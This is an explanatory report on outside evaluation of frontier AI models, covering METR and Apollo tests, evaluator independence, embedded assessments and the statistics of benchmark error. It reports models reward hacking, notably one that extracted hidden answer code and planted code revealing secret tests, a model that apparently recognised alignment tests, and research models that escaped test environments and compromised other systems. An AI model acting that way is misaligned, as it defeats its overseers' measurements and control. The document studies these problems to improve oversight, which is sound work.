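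Models can also become too capable for the tasks to measure their limits. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its main set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or longer. Five months later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the tests, the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

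The problem has persisted. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure", even in public models.

### Running the model and reading the transcripts

Evaluators next set a budget of tokens, attempts and time, then run the model. Their software produces a score, but they also need to read the transcripts, which record each step the model took. OpenAI recommends checking samples of transcripts in every evaluation.

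An evaluation score can be too high because of reward hacking, where the model uses a shortcut that does not show the ability being tested, or because the model already knew the answer. It can be too low because the model refused a task, a missing file made the task impossible, or the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on reading the transcripts. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

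| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement provided little evidence for it.

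Transcripts can also cast doubt on good behaviour. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests it was not holding back. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in comparison samples without the incentive to underperform. The model might therefore have behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

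Some findings from transcripts don't appear in scores. METR saw Mythos 5 misinterpret subtle instructions on difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Someone planning to use the model in research may find these observations more useful than a pass rate.

### From draft to system card

METR wrote the first draft of its summary about Opus 5.5. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version, which appeared in the system card. METR also published the summary on its website, with a note explaining this process.

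Anthropic concludes in the card's executive summary that Opus 5.5 is "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It adds that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It then covers outside tests in one sentence, saying that they "produced findings consistent with this determination".

A hurried reader could mistake "consistent with" for confirmation, which is a stronger claim. Anthropic made this determination under its own safety policy, and METR said explicitly that it had not tried to verify compliance with that policy's thresholds. Where the executive summary cites the outside tests, it does not mention this, nor that METR had access for only 10 business days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the public announcement, is even briefer. It says that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested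 the model before release.

Publication can also come well after the tests. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it date from 23 September. By November, METR had already published a report based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that report for its broader view. Readers of an outside evaluation therefore need to know when the evaluators formed their conclusions and which version of the model they tested.

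OpenAI recommends that reports also describe the harness, the safeguards in place, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. These details let readers judge whether a failure is likely due to the model or the test.

### Present practice and a full audit

An evaluation of one model leaves much of a company's work unexamined. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover the whole company and use confidential information to check its safety and security claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what a developer provides.

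| Level | Duration | What auditors examine | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through an API, with some internal documents and interviews | Some errors in the company's account, though auditors rely heavily on what it tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | One or more systems in greater depth, training and test logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | More about the company as a whole, though auditors could still miss deliberate deception |
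| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, with white-box access, plus any area of concern | Subtler errors and some attempts to deceive |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Whether the company is deceiving auditors about anything significant |

At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to check that it ran them as described. They would also use statistical tests to check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

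They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The Opus 5.5 evaluation involved 10 business days of access and focused on one kind of capability, so it reaches AAL-1 at best.

Brundage and colleagues compared AI evaluation at the end of 2025 with practice in fields such as finance, aviation and food safety, and found shortcomings in seven areas. Public reporting is sparse, and most evaluators have only black-box access. The quality of methods varies, and there are few common standards. Evaluators test a system once, although companies frequently update it. They pay much more attention to models than to how companies manage risk. Participation is voluntary, and evaluators depend on developers' goodwill.

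An evaluation that focuses only on the model can be correct but misleading. A company may protect its public product well while running a riskier version internally, or it may change a filter after the test. For example, the filters against bioweapons requests were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and even a flawless test of the public version of Claude would not have revealed this.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo, and might benefit from more demand for audits. They acknowledge that audits can fail, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and warn that auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients may lose their independence. They still prefer private auditors supervised by government to government audits, because they think governments would struggle to recruit enough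 experts and keep pace with the industry.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial example of such an audit. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research across the company, and had better evidence than in its short pre-release tests because it could use much more internal information. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to take more of METR's reasoning on trust than they do with the short tests.

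## How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator can be separate from a model's developer and still depend on it. The developer may pay for the work, or decide whether the evaluator gets access to the next model. It may have a contractual right to cut passages from the report. The evaluator's staff may have worked for the developer, or may hope to work there. Evaluators who can't run all the tests they need have to rely on data the developer chose to share.

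Money, future access and job prospects can bias an evaluator's judgement without the evaluator noticing. The other two ties can mislead readers even if the evaluator is completely impartial, since findings can be cut from the report or missed because of gaps in the data.

### What METR has disclosed

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses free tokens from them for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that stopped providing tokens would therefore disrupt METR's other work as well as the evaluation of its own models.

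METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that a developer can have control over what an evaluator publishes without paying for the evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

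This right matters even though OpenAI did not use it, because readers of a favourable report can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published. An informal understanding is also least likely to hold when the company and the evaluator disagree about something serious, which is when readers most need the evaluator's opinion.

METR also relied on OpenAI for evidence beyond benchmark scores. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of bad behaviour by the model. METR acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are simply learning to evade the company's monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

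The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 also favoured developers, because participating companies could withdraw without a public announcement. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is. METR acknowledged in the report that its working relationships with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls.

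METR has been cautious about its role for years. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, and asked people not to call them audits. So a developer that cites METR's involvement as proof of oversight is claiming more than METR does.

Some evaluators depend less than others on developers' goodwill. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that Redwood is not very dependent on official relationships with developers, and that losing them "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An organisation that mainly tests unreleased models would lose much more if those relationships ended.

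### Shared staff and funders

Evaluators can also have indirect ties to developers through the people who fund them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced such ties among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. According to Bak-Coleman, who is also studying the AI industry's ties to academia, billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

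Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder within the movement. The issue has become political. Curi (2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

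Bak-Coleman bases his case on public perception. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, staff are to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and suggests imagining the same arrangement with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. He doubts that having a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence.

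The network shows that funders have an opportunity to influence evaluators, but Bak-Coleman does not identify any finding that someone changed as a result. The direction of any influence is also unclear. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer lenient evaluations, while one who fears that AI could cause human extinction might prefer alarming ones. Readers who know only that a donor has ties to the industry therefore can't tell whether to adjust a risk estimate up or down.

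### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

People involved in the Forum responded by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The Forum published the standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. It sets conditions on an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for evaluators. Under the independence conditions, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted the standard early.

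In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argued on 3 December that the AEF-1 standard has serious loopholes. The table compares his three main criticisms with the standard's wording.

| Criticism | Relevant wording | Does the criticism hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No look-back period for past employment | The checklist question covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor | Yes, for this question. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts could still cover a recent job |
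| No rule on pending job offers | The same question applies | Yes, for this question. The general duty could cover an offer, but does not mention one |
| No bar on control by a competitor | The "system provider" must not exercise "organizational or financial control" | Yes. An evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding, but the rule on control covers only the developer whose system is under test |

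One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's autumn 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic. A member of the evaluation team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so the general duty to disclose seems to have worked in this case. However, anyone who read only the checklist answer would have missed the conflict.

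Disclosure worked less well in another case. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show this employment. The researcher may have been entirely fair, but a general duty to disclose lets evaluators decide which ties are relevant. A specific question about past jobs would require them to answer. Such questions are common elsewhere. The journal PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission.

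Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as a possible case of control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's investment can still create a conflict of interest, because the investor might benefit from a harsh report.

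The AI Evaluator Forum has already published stricter wording in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed it in September 2026. They want these evaluators not to be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", including competitors of the company where they work, and to have no other significant business with such companies. Adding this requirement to AEF-1 would fix most of AEF-1's weakness on control.

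Bak-Coleman's other objections would be harder to resolve with a better checklist. Evaluators may soften their findings because they hope to be invited back, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this. Disclosure would not help much, since nearly every evaluator who needs a developer's permission has the same motive. He also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

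In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
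| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is provisional |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
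| Goodfire | Using models' internal states to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The assessors can see much more than an evaluator who tests a finished model through an API. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will provide source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and versions of a model from different stages of training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its assessment, a review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. If those tests miss a kind of deception, a system card based on them will probably omit it too.

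Apollo's publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are better than those METR had in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, and it considers this essential. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

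The rule on conversations with staff gives OpenAI more control. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo finds no log to confirm this. If OpenAI declined to attest to the statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said.

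Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less than employee-level access. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the pilot and approves of all four choices, but he also considers it a retreat from the promise. He adds that Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying the company makes its position as an evaluator awkward.

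The pilot is also shorter than some researchers recommend. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a research paper from September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. One of OpenAI's assessments will last six weeks and another four months. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are required waits before someone moves between an inspector and the company it inspects. Enforcing such a wait would address part of Bak-Coleman's objection about job offers.

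### Why evaluators accept these terms

The main argument for cooperating with developers is that only they can currently provide deep access to their systems. An evaluator who refuses all conditions can't inspect training records, unreleased models or internal monitoring. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving Hugging Face, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from more embedded work, but its argument does not depend on its motives. A test just before release can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still training it.

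OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. The same would have been true of evaluators with no ties to the companies.

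METR defends its arrangement with OpenAI on similar grounds. It thinks developers can reasonably check outside reports for trade secrets, since they can then share technical details they would otherwise withhold. It also thinks evaluators can develop better methods if they start without the "additional friction" of formal oversight. This is a good reason to run pilots, but it weakens as companies and governments begin to rely on the results.

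More access does not automatically produce better evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). Six people could spend four months inside a company and learn little about whether its models are safe unless they have a specific claim to examine, a test that could show it to be false, and permission to publish the answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around developers' safety claims. One of the four claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Evidence of such an incentive would refute the claim, but finding none would support it only as far as Apollo had been able to look. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

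The choice of what to assess also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. All four of OpenAI's assessments deal with how models behave, how they are trained or how the company monitors them, so even if they are excellent, they will reveal little about whether ChatGPT gives bad medical advice.

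### Paying for evaluators and protecting them

Other industries still have these conflicts, but they limit what companies control. Listed companies generally pay their own auditors. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that an independent board accredits those auditors under government oversight. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, but a regulator examines the evidence and decides whether a drug is safe and effective. Payment by the company is less of a problem when someone else sets the standards and can reject the work.

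The Federation proposes a similar system for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Because developers would not choose their auditors, an auditor could not win the next assignment by pleasing the company. This would address a motive that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address. The weakness is that joining the fee scheme would be voluntary. If audits were voluntary too, the companies with the most to hide could avoid them.

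Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a simpler arrangement: frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The plan describes current philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small. With a pooled fund, an evaluator would not depend on a single developer for its income. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, would start the fund and provide the first money. Evaluators would then depend on the industry as a whole unless people outside the industry decided who received the grants.

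Neither proposal would be enough if developers could still refuse access or suppress a report. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore ask companies to give embedded evaluators access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. They also want evaluators to keep their funding after unflattering findings and to have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Evaluators who test public models without permission face legal risks too, and Stanford HAI's workshop account, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, calls for legal protections for third-party evaluators.

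The letter would also limit developers' control over publication. They could ask only for temporary redactions, and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's own principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a system card overstates a model's reliability, because users continue to rely on the card during the delay.

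Evaluators could improve their reports without waiting for new institutions. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal based on 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, recommends that reports identify the auditor and describe the scope, methods, access, integrity of the process and arrangements for review. Developers could include this information with the outside results in their system cards. When deciding how much weight to give a claim that outside tests agreed with the company's own, readers would then know, for example, that the evaluator had 10 days of access and that the developer could block its conclusions.

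## How is the uncertainty of a result worked out?

A test gives only an estimate, even when the evaluator has no ties to the developer. Other questions on the same subject would have produced a slightly different score, and a second run of the same questions might too. Statisticians can calculate the size of this error with a short formula. But the formula doesn't account for the effects of a larger token budget, a different harness or a different rule for marking cheating, which can change a score far more.

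### Sampling error

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. The 500 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that the testers could have asked. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either side of the score, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers drew many fresh samples of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score on questions of this kind.

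Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root. The formula is also unreliable when the failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model never fails during a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so testers need another way to calculate how often it might fail.

The formula works only if the questions are independent, and in many tests they are not. A reading test may have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, corrects for this by adding a term to the ordinary variance (the square of the standard error) for every pair of questions in the same group.

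Suppose the 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores in the same group. Each question has four others in its group, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 3, from 3.5 points either side to about 6. The test is then as precise as one with about 167 independent questions.

The correction can be large. When Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. It was nearly twice the simple one on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each asked in ten languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was unusual in giving confidence intervals for such tests, but Miller concludes that the intervals for reading comprehension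 were probably too narrow.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 500 questions, and the questions are independent. Its interval, from about 81% to 87%, overlaps with the first model's. If testers treat the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 4 points, plus or minus 4.8, so the models might be equally good.

This method ignores that both models answered the same questions and mostly got the same ones wrong. Suppose both were right on 375 questions and both were wrong on 55. Of the remaining 70, the second model alone was right on 45 and the first alone on 25. If testers calculate the standard error from the difference on each question, the second model leads by 4 points, plus or minus 3.3, so its lead is now unlikely to be due to chance.

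The general formula for this paired comparison is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions, and the interval narrows as they agree more. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two tests, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, though a reader might prefer Dreadnought. One of the tests Dreadnought wins has just 164 questions, and the other has clustered questions.

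Readers can't make a paired comparison from two models' average scores. They need the result for each question, or at least the correlation between the models' results. Miller therefore recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

Results for each question also show where a new model is worse than the old one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. A higher average can hide these losses, which a section on limitations should mention.

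Before running a test, evaluators can calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect. Miller estimates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Correcting an arithmetic error lowers this to about 727, because Miller's assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference between the models, not 1/9. With the same correction, a test of 198 questions, each asked once, can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Asking each question ten times reduces that to about 7 points. If a card reports no significant improvement on such a small test, the model may still have improved considerably.

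### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The variance of a score therefore has two parts, one from differences between questions and one from differences between answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking it four times reduces the variance by half. Asking more times can't reduce it by more than two-thirds.

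Testers should average the scores for each question before calculating the standard error. Treating 500 questions asked four times each as 2,000 separate questions would make the result look more precise than it is.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its word choices, is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests for processing, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance for outside evaluators comes from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes.

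The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The ordinary formula suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for chance in the choice of questions, which doesn't apply when the set is fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who plans to ask a model new questions needs the generalized figure.

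NIST also demonstrates a method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. It often gives narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. NIST applied it to 22 models and found that similar average scores can come with different patterns of variation. A set of models scored about 83% on both a task about simple tables and a task about logical fallacies. Each model was more consistent when it answered the same table question again than when it repeated a fallacy question, but its performance varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions.

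This difference affects how useful a weakness statement can be. A model card can warn users about a kind of question that the model always fails on, but if the model fails unpredictably, users may have to check every answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar argument. The researchers ran 14 models several times on the same tasks and often got different outcomes under identical conditions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

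METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mixture of the two patterns in GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Budget and harness

The Princeton researchers were commenting on a draft guide to automated testing, which NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers statistical analysis and uncertainty, but in a passage the researchers quote, NIST warns that the analysis may not account for factors such as the format of the prompt or the conditions in which the model works.

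The token budget can have a large effect on a result. In its advice to outside evaluators, OpenAI reports that performance on a simulated network attack improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. Thousands of extra attempts at 10 million tokens would have produced a narrow confidence interval around a score far below what the model could achieve.

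AISI later found similar effects on other tests. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

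A fixed token budget causes a systematic error because long tasks need more tokens. A model with a small budget may get a full attempt at every short task but run out partway through the long ones. Testers may then mistake the shortage of tokens for a lack of ability. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

AISI measured this effect on time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had originally chosen the smaller budget to measure and compare horizons across models. It warned that its longer estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so part of the uncertainty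 comes from a shortage of long tasks.

Giving a model more tokens does not always improve its results. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Evaluators therefore need to test a published limit on a model's hacking ability at several budgets, though the budget may matter much less for a published limit on its medical advice.

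The harness can also change the result. OpenAI notes that switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness changed both the scores and the cost on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research. The result can also depend on which company runs the model. Providers sometimes compress a model or reduce how much text it can take in, and NAAIMES warns that the same model may then have materially different capabilities.

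Weak elicitation makes scores too low, but testers can also make them too high by trying many prompts on the same questions and reporting the best result. The winning prompt may just happen to suit those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends choosing the prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

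### Grading errors and construct validity

Graders make mistakes too, whether they are people, programs or other language models. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 77%, and a model that is right 95% of the time would score 90.5%. The second model's score drops further because it has more correct answers for the grader to reject. Asking more questions would only make testers more certain of the wrong figure. NAAIMES therefore recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample to estimate the grader's error rate.

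Errors in an answer key can also make a model appear to have a weakness. The Princeton University researchers found such errors in τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service. When a model was confident and correct but the key was wrong, the test counted the model as overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, almost all the models did better at predicting their own success. A model card based on the original test might have overstated a real weakness.

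Even perfect grading would not guarantee construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each article defined the ability being tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

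About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For example, researchers disagree about what makes a model "harmless", so a high score for harmlessness may mean little to a reader who defines it differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

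Bean and colleagues give AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, as an example of how the choice of questions can mislead. AIME does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a test that demands a strict answer format partly measures whether a model can follow formatting rules, because a model that knows the answer may still lose marks for the format.

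When two experts assessed the same article for the review, they agreed only moderately, which is understandable for questions such as whether a definition is contested. The sample also ends in 2024 and consists of academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers run before a release. The review therefore shows that weak construct validity was common in published benchmarks, but not how common it is in the tests behind the system cards of 2026.

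Evaluators can check construct validity partly by comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these tests should agree less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. If every test produces the same ranking, the tests may be measuring something general, such as the size of the model. Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are valid, because they can share the same flaw.

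### Reward hacking and METR's time horizons

A model's cheating can create more uncertainty than all the sampling error in a test. METR's time horizons are an example. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

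METR's software and staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. This review can change the result substantially. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 initially appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified successes that came from reward hacking.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's June 2026 evaluation, and human review did not settle what its result should be. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to grade it. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and each option requires a guess about what the model would have done without cheating.

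METR's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. This is probably too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The highest estimate, more than 270 hours, counts these attempts as successes. It is probably too high, since the model may have cheated because it could not find a solution.

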